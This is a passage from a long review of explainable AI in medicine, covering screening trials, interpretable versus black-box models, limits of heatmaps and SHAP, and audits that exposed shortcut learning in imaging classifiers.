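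The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

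The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than standard screening. They decided in advance that it would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so it passed narrowly. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc ran a headline announcing a 12 per cent cut. Sensitivity rose significantly in statistical terms, and the radiologists had fewer images to read. For someone running a screening programme, this is good evidence for adopting the system, and none of it depends on knowing how the software computes its scores.

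The trial also gives some information about an individual woman's chance of having cancer, though less than she might want. The published rates imply that about 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had breast cancer. Screening found between 6 and 7 of those cancers, and it also recalled about 15 women who did not have the disease. A recalled woman therefore had roughly a 30 per cent chance of cancer. Her radiologist can start from that figure, but the trial cannot show whether she has the disease. Grote argues more generally that good overall performance may not show whether a model is reliable in a particular case.

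The figures are even harder to apply to a woman at a hospital outside the programme. Grote thinks the drug analogy fails here, because a model can lose accuracy when it moves to another hospital in the same city, whereas researchers often expect a drug's effects to carry over if the trial included patients like the new ones. A company may also have updated its software several times between a trial's first patient and its publication, while a drug stays the same molecule. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so a hospital that let the software clear low-scoring mammograms by itself could not cite the trial in its defence. England began its own trial in November 2026, which is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

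Sometimes a doctor can reasonably act on an unexplained score even though it is usually a false alarm. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms had looked normal but whom software had classed as high risk. Over 27 months, the researchers counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. There were 4.8 per 1,000 women who had an additional MRI scan and 26.1 per 1,000 women who did not.

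On those figures, scanning about 47 women prevents one such failure. About 97 per cent of the women without a scan had no failure during the trial, so the score was a poor guide to what would happen to any one of them. But a scan is a modest burden, and a woman can sensibly accept one without knowing what in her mammogram raised the score. The trial doesn't show that the software selects women better than another method would, because every woman in it had a high score. The researchers point to an earlier trial, DENSE, which selected women by breast density and reduced interval cancers by less (4.1 per 1,000 women, against 19.4), though the trials may have differed in other ways.

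### Models that a doctor can follow

Rudin proposes building constraints into the model, such as a cap on the number of variables or a rule that the output can never fall when a certain variable rises. Suppose the hospital replaces its pneumonia network with a score that gives two points for low blood oxygen and one each for fever, a raised white cell count and fast breathing. A table based on past patients converts the total into a probability. The doctor can check the sum in her head and notice if a nurse has mistyped the temperature. She can also see that the score leaves out the patient's recent chemotherapy, and allow for it.

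Rudin illustrates the last two advantages with COMPAS, the rearrest model. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that they have to account for it themselves. It also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73 per cent.

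She also calls it a myth that interpretability always makes a model less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful variables such as laboratory results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by interpreting the results and correcting the faults they found in the data. Cinà and colleagues mention a medical example, a stroke prediction model that Rudin helped to develop. It matched the most accurate machine learning algorithms and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

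Images are harder, because a sum of points for pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains there, but thinks researchers can build some interpretability into the network. Grote discusses an example by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues, who trained a network to tell malignant from benign lumps on mammograms. Radiologists first outlined the edges of lumps on some of the training images, because they judge a lump partly by its edge. The network learned typical examples of such edges, called prototypes, and training penalised it for relying on other parts of the image. It highlights a region of a new mammogram, compares it with the prototypes and bases its estimate of malignancy on the resemblance, so a radiologist can look at the prototype and disagree.

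The network was nearly as accurate as radiologists. They scored 0.91 on a measure of how often a malignant lump receives a higher rating than a benign one, and the network scored about 0.84. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, so nobody knows how much making the network interpretable reduced its accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that prototypes reduce diagnostic errors, either.

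Prototypes leave an interpretability gap too. The radiologist can see that the network has matched two edges, but not whether it matched them by shape, brightness or texture. An ordinary deep network still measures the resemblance, so she has to guess, and she will probably guess the feature she would have used. The gap is narrower than with a heatmap, because training directed the network towards edges and she has an example to compare. Faithfulness is also less of a concern because the resemblance does enter the calculation, though a faithful match can still produce a wrong diagnosis.

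Grote describes the BagNet, another design that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. A heatmap of those scores is faithful to the model by construction. CheXNet's full map also adds up to its score, apart from the constant. But each cell of that map depends on a much wider area of the radiograph than the block it covers, so the colours locate the evidence less exactly. This supports Grote's remark that the line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is blurry. He asks whether it matters if a map of the important regions is part of a network's last layers or is added on top of them.

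Grote doubts that simple models such as regression models and decision trees will replace a deep network that performs extremely well on a clinical task. A decision tree with enough branches is hard to follow anyway. He favours hybrids such as the prototype network and the BagNet, partly because he would rather have a model that performs steadily across hospitals than one that excels in some and fails badly in others. He finds post-hoc heatmaps useful for spotting glaring shortcuts, but thinks they cannot solve the problem of opaque models by themselves.

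### Reasons for the patient

Holm challenges the Validation View with an example from Bjerring and Busch (2020). An opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and lists the likely side effects. She asks why that would be better than the alternatives. Her doctor can only reply that the system is usually right.

Holm argues that this falls short even by the standards of evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to combine the best evidence with the patient's values. In shared decision-making, doctor and patient weigh the options together using shared information, but that information doesn't include the reason for the recommendation. He limits the claim to decisions of this kind and accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system simply because it has proved accurate. His objection probably doesn't apply to MASAI, since patients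 hardly need to deliberate about how many radiologists read a mammogram, but it does apply to the choice of breast surgery.

Holm also argues that no output, however accurate, can decide the treatment. He imagines a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she cares about. He is surely right, but his example doesn't show that Hannah needs an explanation of the model. She needs to know what each treatment would probably do to her, which she could learn from trials of the treatments. A chart of the features behind the model's ranking wouldn't show her this, and it may mislead her if those features are only correlates of a good outcome. Grote would instead have patients learn from the doctor or a consent form how the system works in general.

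The argument is stronger when the features have names and a known medical role. If the chart showed that the model ranked removal of both breasts first because of an inherited mutation, the doctor could explain that such mutations raise the risk of cancer in the other breast. The patient would have a reason she could weigh. Holm thinks post-hoc methods could in principle supply such reasons, so his reply does support post-hoc explanation. But it supports an interpretable model at least as well, and gives little support to a heatmap whose meaning the doctor has to guess.

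### Testing and explaining together

Cinà and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations more directly. They call the choice between testing a system and explaining it "a false dichotomy", because developers should test every system thoroughly and can consider separately whether it needs explanations. Software that reconstructs images in the background might not need them, but a tool that predicts a patient's risk of complications might need them if doctors are supposed to assess the reasons behind the risk.

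Cinà and colleagues also think the critics expect too much of trials, which are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and soon go out of date. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. Since most experimental drugs fail in trials, they are reluctant to start many trials of software whose workings nobody understands. Explanations could help developers to discard implausible models before a trial, or to decide which patient characteristics the trial should balance between its groups.

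The critics already accept this use of explanations because it concerns the model, not one patient. But a developer risks discarding a good model, such as the one in Carriero and colleagues' kidney disease simulation, because it looks implausible.

Cinà and colleagues answer the drug analogy by comparing AI to a radiography machine, which only trained specialists may operate because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. They think AI is more like this machine than like aspirin, since it can be biased against some groups of patients or become unreliable when its input data change. They add that not knowing how a drug works is a gap to close, not an example for other technologies to follow. But a radiographer's training covers how the machine fails, and a heatmap doesn't give a doctor comparable knowledge unless someone has measured how the heatmap behaves when the model is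 wrong. Cinà and colleagues also recommend using a simple interpretable model wherever possible, so they defend post-hoc explanations mainly for cases where such a model isn't possible.

### When the less accurate system does more good

In the 2023 paper, Hatherley and colleagues use London's own phrase against him, arguing that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a "lethal prejudice" because patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, especially when the algorithm seems opaque. Some doctors also care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one study, a pathologist wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for the pathologist to judge.

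Doctors could make more correct diagnoses with an interpretable system than with a more accurate black box if they followed it more often. In a hypothetical example, doctors working alone diagnose 80 of every 100 patients correctly, and whether they follow a system's output is unrelated to whether it is right. A black box is right for 90 patients, but the doctors follow it for only 20 and use their own judgement for the rest. They diagnose 18 of those 20 correctly and 64 of the other 80, a total of 82. An interpretable system is right for only 85 patients, but the doctors follow it for 80. They diagnose 68 of those 80 correctly and 16 of the other 20, a total of 84.

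Hatherley and colleagues mean this as a case for interpretable models only. They reject post-hoc explanations, partly because these add further uncertainty. Yet if greater use were all that mattered, a heatmap that persuaded doctors to follow the black box for 80 patients would do even better. The doctors would then diagnose 88 correctly, even if the colours were meaningless. The case for the interpretable system therefore depends on doctors using it more selectively, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. They may not be able to do this, since research cited by Grote suggests that people struggle to detect glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they have too much information to take in.

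## The case for showing explanations to clinicians

Defenders of post-hoc explanations think the explanations can help doctors follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Hatherley rejected such explanations in a 2023 paper, but two years later co-wrote the leading defence of them with Aastrup Munch and Bjerring. The three concede that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, that it does not by itself justify accepting an output, and that it can make doctors rely on software too much. But they argue that the black-box problem is several separate problems that no single remedy could solve, and that explanations ease some of them.

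### Predicting what the model will do

Hatherley and colleagues claim that one benefit of explanations is functional understanding of a medical model, which means knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs without knowing the calculation in between. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) uses an alarm clock to distinguish functional from mechanistic explanation. The clock beeps because a circuit has closed, which is a mechanistic explanation, and because its owner set it to wake her, which is a functional one. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to a changed input. They argue that a doctor who can do this is better placed to decide how much weight an output deserves and to explain her reasoning to the patient.

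For this to work, the explanation has to lead the clinician to correct predictions about the changes she cares about, and SHAP does not guarantee that. The model puts the surgical risk of the 82-year-old with low oxygen at 60 per cent, and SHAP attributes 30 of those points to her oxygen. Her doctor might therefore expect the output to fall to 30 per cent if her oxygen returned to normal. But the model's average output for 82-year-olds is 20 per cent, and that average includes patients with low oxygen, who score 60. Those with normal oxygen must score below 20, so her output would fall by more than 40 points. The SHAP values correctly divide up one output, but the doctor has misread them as forecasts of how it would change.

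A heatmap lets the doctor predict even less. She can guess that covering the red patch would lower the score, but she can't tell what would happen to the score if the consolidation cleared and the feeding tube stayed in place, because both are inside the patch.

Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in support because he argues that a model can aid understanding without being literally true. But he rejects the purely functional understanding that they defend, and says that anyone who settles for it has chosen to "embrace the black box". He thinks people who change a few inputs and watch the output are generalising from very little, and their conclusions may not hold for different patients. He prefers to give users a simpler model that approximates the original, provided they know where the approximation is inaccurate.

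### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the most careful version of the argument that explanations need not be true. He grants the critics that an explanation computes something different from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He denies that it therefore provides no significant understanding, because successful scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. His main example, like Holm's, is the ideal gas law,

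$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. Fleisher thinks LIME's linear model simplifies a network in the same way, and so isolates the features that mattered for one output.

The comparison holds only if users know where the explanation fails, as physicists do with the gas law. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains that physicists know this because they can write a more exact equation with extra terms for the interactions between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature, those terms contribute almost nothing. At high pressure they matter, so physicists switch to another equation. She contrasts this with a pollution model from the Dutch health institute, which saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only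 five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shortcut attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed it.

When a doctor is trying to decide whether a patient has pneumonia, the usual heatmap distorts the evidence by leaving out the findings against that diagnosis.

Sullivan proposes a test that an explanation could pass or fail for each patient. Write $b$ for the black box, $X$ for all the patient's features and $I_e$ for the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

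$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I_e$$

The test requires that removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features leave the output unchanged. For a radiograph, the software would blank out every combination of regions outside the red patch and rerun the network each time. Ten such regions give 1,023 combinations, and the blanks themselves might change the output. A pass would still be valuable because it would show that the network could reach this output without the portable marker. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the test, and she judged that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations.

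*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also replies that interpretable models are simplifications too. A short decision tree simplifies the disease much as LIME simplifies the network. That is true, but the hospital can measure the harm done by the tree's simplifications, because the wrong diagnoses they cause lower the tree's measured accuracy. A black box's accuracy figures don't measure how accurate the explanation is. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) suggests the sensible standard that an explanation need not be literally true but must fit the model's observed behaviour and be useful. It is hard to check whether a heatmap meets that standard, because it yields so few testable predictions.

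The critics' distinction between explaining the model and explaining the disease still applies. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that it would apply even to a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation, because neither accuracy nor faithfulness tests how the disease works. But they accept that an accurate model is enough for prediction.

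### Reasons a clinician can give

Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can still give a clinician evidence to justify her own decision, especially when combined with institutional explanations. An institutional explanation, a term from Theunissen and Browning's *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022), describes how people built, tested and maintain a system, including what data they used, what they did about bias, whether they worked with clinicians and how often they will audit it.

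Such information can be useful in practice. A doctor who knows that developers trained a melanoma detector mainly on light skin will rely on it less for a patient with dark skin. Accuracy figures alone can mislead doctors. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 per cent accurate on sharp, well-lit images. In real clinics, where many images were blurred or off centre, it performed much worse and sometimes could not read them at all.

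But Theunissen and Browning think an institutional explanation may be enough by itself, and that post-hoc explanations depend on it, "not vice-versa". A defender of heatmaps therefore has to show that the map adds something about the particular patient, which it sometimes could. Suppose the hospital has documented that the network occasionally responds to the portable marker, and that half of its outputs are wrong when it does. Only the map could alert the doctor that this had probably happened with the film in front of her. She would then have a good reason to discount the output, though most of the justification would come from the documentation, because without it she would be guessing what the patch on the map meant.

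The critics' latest answer is to separate justification from explanation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use the distinction between motivating reasons, which produced a decision, and normative reasons, which count in its favour. They argue that an explanation needs motivating reasons and that post-hoc methods cannot provide them, so developers should aim for systems that people can justify. In the pneumonia case, the normative reasons for antibiotics might be the consolidation on the film, the fever and the system's record in trials, all of which the doctor can give without a heatmap.

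Hatherley and colleagues agree that a good justification for a decision need not be the real reason for it. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when he is actually worried about his own role. Lack of money is still a good reason to refuse. But they note that he would have refused even with money in the budget, so nobody can rely on his stated reason to predict what he will do. The same problem arises when a doctor writes that the model detected consolidation when it had responded to the marker. Her prescription may be right for this patient, but the model could give the same output for the next patient with a marker and clear lungs.

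### Doctors' own explanations

Defenders also accuse the critics of a double standard. A radiologist who says she diagnosed pneumonia because of a patchy white area may be reconstructing her reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, and are often biased and encourage overconfidence. Other doctors rely on them anyway. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) draws a speculative connection to psychological work by Nisbett and Wilson and by Mercier and Sperber, according to which people often give plausible accounts of decisions whose real causes they don't know. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds that doctors ordinarily work with the best explanation available and do not expect a perfect one.

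The comparison helps the defenders only if doctors trust their colleagues because of the explanations, and that trust probably has other grounds. According to Theunissen and Browning, a doctor defending her own reliability would mention her supervised training and the kinds of case she is comfortable with. The equivalent for software is its design and test results, which is close to what the critics want. The premise can even support the opposite conclusion. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an argument that requiring explanations from AI is arbitrary because human medical decisions are often opaque. Holding AI and doctors to the same standard would allow a hospital to show heatmaps without giving it a reason to do so.

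A doctor can also ask a colleague why he thinks it is pneumonia and not a collapsed lung, or whether a normal white cell count would change his mind. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) draws on social science research which found that explanations between people are a form of dialogue through which they hold one another to account. A colleague also makes claims that she can check. If he says there is consolidation in the left lower lobe, she can look at the film and see whether he is right, however he arrived at the idea. She can't check a red patch in this way because it doesn't state a finding.

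Defenders could answer that doctors can test software in ways they cannot test a colleague. A doctor can cover the portable marker on an X-ray and run the network again within seconds, whereas a radiologist cannot forget having seen the marker. This seems a better reply than pointing to human failings, but it supports interactive tools and does little to justify showing a fixed picture beside the output.

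Cinà and colleagues compare explanations with p-values, which many researchers misunderstand. That isn't a good reason to abandon significance tests, and the remedy is training, which European rules already cover for medical devices. However, a p-value has an exact definition, so a teacher can show a student that a reading is wrong. No one can teach the correct reading of a highlighted patch over the lung without first establishing what such patches mean for the model that produced it.

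Hatherley and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing" as another safeguard. The software might withhold its output for 30 seconds, or until the doctor has recorded her own judgement. This should reduce automation bias but may do less about confirmation bias, because a doctor who has just written "pneumonia" is most likely to see the red patch as agreement.

### When the map looks wrong

The remaining argument is that explanations help doctors catch errors. Hatherley and colleagues rely on a study by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with heatmaps were better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Cinà and colleagues suggest that doctors weigh an explanation against other findings, as they do when a CT scan shows a mass that looks infectious but blood tests show no sign of infection.

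Clinicians can use an explanation to check an AI output only if the explanation tends to look different when the output is wrong. Theunissen and Browning warn that a confusing explanation can make users distrust a correct result, and a clear one can make them trust a mistake. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that, in clinical research, almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but not necessarily how well they tell good advice from bad.

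Defenders can make the narrower claim that an implausible heat map is a useful warning, even if a plausible one is worth very little. The interpretability gap matters much less when the map highlights the wrong place, as with the portable marker. If it highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor doesn't need to know whether the network responded to the bone, a metal clip or the edge of the film, because none of them is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia.

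Invented figures can illustrate how large the difference could be. Suppose the software outputs "pneumonia" for 1,000 patients and is right about 850 of them. Suppose also that the heat map's highlighted area falls outside the lungs for 2 per cent of the correct outputs and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Position of the heat | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the lungs | 17 | 30 | 64% |
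| Inside the lungs | 833 | 120 | 13% |
| All outputs | 850 | 150 | 15% |

Heat outside the lungs raises the chance of an error from 15 to 64 per cent, while heat inside them lowers it only to 13 per cent. Because heat outside the lungs is a warning, its absence has to be reassuring, but only slightly here, since 120 of the 150 errors occur with heat inside the lungs. In those cases, the network may have relied on the right area and still misclassified an old scar as pneumonia. A doctor who feels much more confident after seeing heat over the lung is therefore making a mistake, even though heat elsewhere is a useful warning.

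The warning is useful only if the explanation method highlights areas outside the lungs more often for wrong outputs than for correct ones. If it did so for 20 per cent of each, there would be 200 such maps, 30 of them with wrong outputs. That is 15 per cent, the same as the error rate for all outputs, so the doctor could not use such a map to judge whether an output was wrong.

False reassurance is also the more serious mistake, because it can lead to a missed diagnosis, while a false warning usually leads only to a second look at the film. This favours using heat maps as warnings, except where there is no time for a second look. *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler, 2024) argues that a well-designed black box may be ethically preferable to a poorly designed explainable system when time is short. Where there is more time, a hospital could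 have the software display the map only when the heat falls outside the lungs. Doctors would still get the warnings but would see far fewer reassuring maps.

Doctors can also be wrong about what is implausible. Heart failure is a common cause of fluid in the lungs, but a heat map that highlights the heart may look misplaced to a doctor when the output is "fluid in the lungs". A list of named features can be even more misleading. Theunissen and Browning discuss a neural network that accurately predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. These patients did better because hospitals treated them sooner and more intensively, but doctors thought the prediction was absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A list of influential features would have put asthma at the top without mentioning the extra care.

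A doctor who took that list as proof of an error would have rejected an accurate prediction. She would still have been right to hesitate, because a hospital that used the predictions to send asthmatic patients home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. An odd explanation is a reason to investigate, and the fault may lie in the model, the explanation, the hospital's planned use of the output or the doctor's own expectations. She will rarely have time to find out which while the patient waits. But if a new scanner prints its label in a different corner and the heat map begins to highlight that corner, she may be the first to notice, and her report would give the developers something specific to test.

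## The case for explanations in auditing models

Developers who receive such a report can use explanations to audit the model over many patients, which the doctor has no time to do. Most critics accept this use of explanations. Cinà and colleagues discuss the view that explanations could help trained professionals, such as developers and auditors, but be dangerous when shown to untrained users.

Accuracy figures cannot replace such an audit, because a model can score well on test data and still be "right for the wrong reason" (Borra, Dey and colleagues, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, 2026).

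### From a heatmap to a tested fault

Imagine an auditor checking the pneumonia network before a hospital buys it. She might work like this:

1. She chooses radiographs by a fixed rule, not by hand. The sample includes correct outputs, false alarms and missed pneumonias, with enough films from each scanner, ward, sex and age group to compare them.
2. She produces a heatmap for every film, using the same method and settings.
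3. She looks for features that keep attracting heat but have no medical bearing on pneumonia, such as a marker, a cable or the edge of the film. She counts them separately for right and wrong outputs.
4. She turns what she sees into a hypothesis that could fail. If the network relies on the portable marker, its score should fall when the marker goes and rise when she adds the marker to a film that had none.
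5. She runs that experiment, or tests the network on films from a hospital that doesn't use the marker.
6. If the hypothesis holds, the developer retrains the network, the hospital restricts its use to films without the problem, or nobody buys it.

The heatmaps only suggest which shortcut to test for, and the experiment confirms it. A heatmap can highlight a marker that the network ignores, because some methods highlight any sharp edge. But if the score drops whenever the auditor removes the marker, and hardly moves when she removes other patches of the same size, the network must be responding to the marker. Covering the marker with a black rectangle can distort the result, because the rectangle is unusual on a radiograph and the network may react to it. Swapping in a marker from another film avoids this.

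### Markers, ink and shoulders

The best-known discoveries concern models that are now several years old, and explanations contributed more to some discoveries than to others. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet, trained it on radiographs from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested it on radiographs from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random radiograph with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

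| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital without looking at the film | 0.861 |

The network did much worse on films from either hospital alone than on films from both combined. In the combined set, most comparisons are between a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it, so a network can get most of them right by identifying the hospital. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the films from these two systems.

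Heatmaps of that second network highlighted laterality markers, the letters marking left or right on the film. But many other parts of the image also helped the network identify the hospital, so covering the letters would probably not have hidden it. To test whether a pneumonia network would exploit the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They drew sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new films from the training hospitals. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, performance on the training hospitals improved, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This experiment established that the network used the shortcut, and the heatmaps contributed little to that finding.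 It also suggests balancing the disease rates before training as a remedy.

Shortcuts have turned up in approved products too. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues studied how the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin affects a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. The ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, causing more false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). This is probably because doctors mark the moles that worry them, which would make ink a good predictor of melanoma in the training images.

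Explanations played a larger part in an audit of covid-19 detectors. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a detector the way other researchers had been building them. The X-rays with covid came from scientific publications and websites, and those without it came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from Valencia, Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance, and simpler networks lost as much. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid on it.

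The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the film and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of the markers and the shoulders. In one pair of films, they gave the negative film the marker from the positive one. The class score rose by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds of covid by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the score more. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive films, and the predicted odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from single films, so they show that a marker can affect the network's output, but not how often a marker determines it.

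A test at a new hospital would have exposed this network without any heatmaps. But some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or back to front, in films from both sources. If more men than women have covid at both hospitals, a network that has partly learned to recognise men will also pass the external test. They conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches the clinic. Their results support the somewhat weaker claim that accuracy at a second hospital can't rule out a shortcut and that heatmaps are one way to find possible shortcuts to test by experiment.

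### Images that ask "what if?"

A heatmap can point to a marker, but it is of little use for a colour cast, which covers the whole image. For faults like this, auditors can use counterfactual images. A counterfactual image is a version of a real image that a generative model has altered just enough to make the classifier give a different output. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the image, $t$ for the output the auditor wants and $G$ for the generative model. Training pushes $G$ to produce realistic images for which

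$$f(G(x,t)) \approx t \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(G(x,t),\,f(x)) \approx x$$

The first condition requires the altered image to get the output $t$. The second requires that $G$ can undo its own changes, which discourages it from swapping one mole for another.

In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this technique to audit five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them from phone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. For each mole, the generative model made one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. They said which one looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the researchers turned these descriptions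 into a list of options, which the dermatologists could add to.

The most common difference was in pigment, which dermatologists also use in diagnosis. The malignant version had darker pigment in most pairs, although one classifier associated dark pigment with benign moles in magnified images, a type absent from its training data. The pairs also differed in ways that have no clear role in diagnosis, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42 per cent of the pairs of magnified images.

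To check that finding, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 magnified images in the dataset and ran the classifiers again. As the counterfactual images had suggested, a pinker tint made one classifier more likely to output benign and another more likely to output malignant. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter the result for the same mole. The researchers could not test most of the other features as cleanly, because no reliable tool could add hair or change the skin's texture without changing anything else. Darker surrounding skin was also associated with malignant outputs. The researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor light, but either would be a concern for patients with dark skin.

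Counterfactual images can also mislead. An earlier version of the technique rewarded the generative model for making its "malignant" images resemble real images that the classifier had labeled malignant. If those real images contained more rulers, the generative model might add a ruler even if rulers did not affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues removed that reward so that the generative model would make only changes that affected the output. Their audit also reveals little about features that seldom appeared in the images, which could include surgical ink.

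More recent tools use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one for retinal images, and Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, built another for tissue slides. One of their classifiers looks for a genetic marker of some bowel cancers. Laboratories stain slides differently, so the classifier might have learned to recognise the stain instead of the tissue. The researchers made two hybrids from each original and its counterfactual, one with only the stain changed and one with only the tissue changed. With $s$ for the classifier's score, the share of the change due to the stain is

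$$\phi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac12\bigl[s(\text{stain changed}) - s(\text{original})\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[s(\text{both changed}) - s(\text{tissue changed})\bigr]$$

This is the SHAP calculation for two features, averaged over the two possible orders. Most of the change came from the tissue, which is evidence in the classifier's favour. However, software can't separate stain from tissue perfectly, and the calculation doesn't test for shortcuts other than stain.

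### Faults that nobody suspects

An audit that begins with heatmaps works only if somebody notices the signs of a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately building faults into models. They trained networks to estimate bone age from radiographs of children's hands, after pasting a hospital tag onto every film from one age group. For other networks, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag. They repeated the work with knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

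To decide which networks had learned the shortcut, they used an intervention. If $j$ is the class that went with the signal in training, their score is

$$P\bigl(\text{output is } j \text{ after adding the signal} \;\big|\; \text{output was not } j \text{ before}\bigr)$$

A network counted as flawed if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then scored the heatmaps for visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and more than 0.75 a strong one. They tried four heatmap methods, but not Grad-CAM. On tagged hand films, the flawed networks' heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map of the tag alone. An auditor who suspects the tag can therefore find it by looking at films that contain it. For the blurred background the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps were poor even at confirming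 a suspicion. The sound networks ignored the tag, but their heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the map of the tag, which makes heat over a marker a much weaker sign of a shortcut than it looks.

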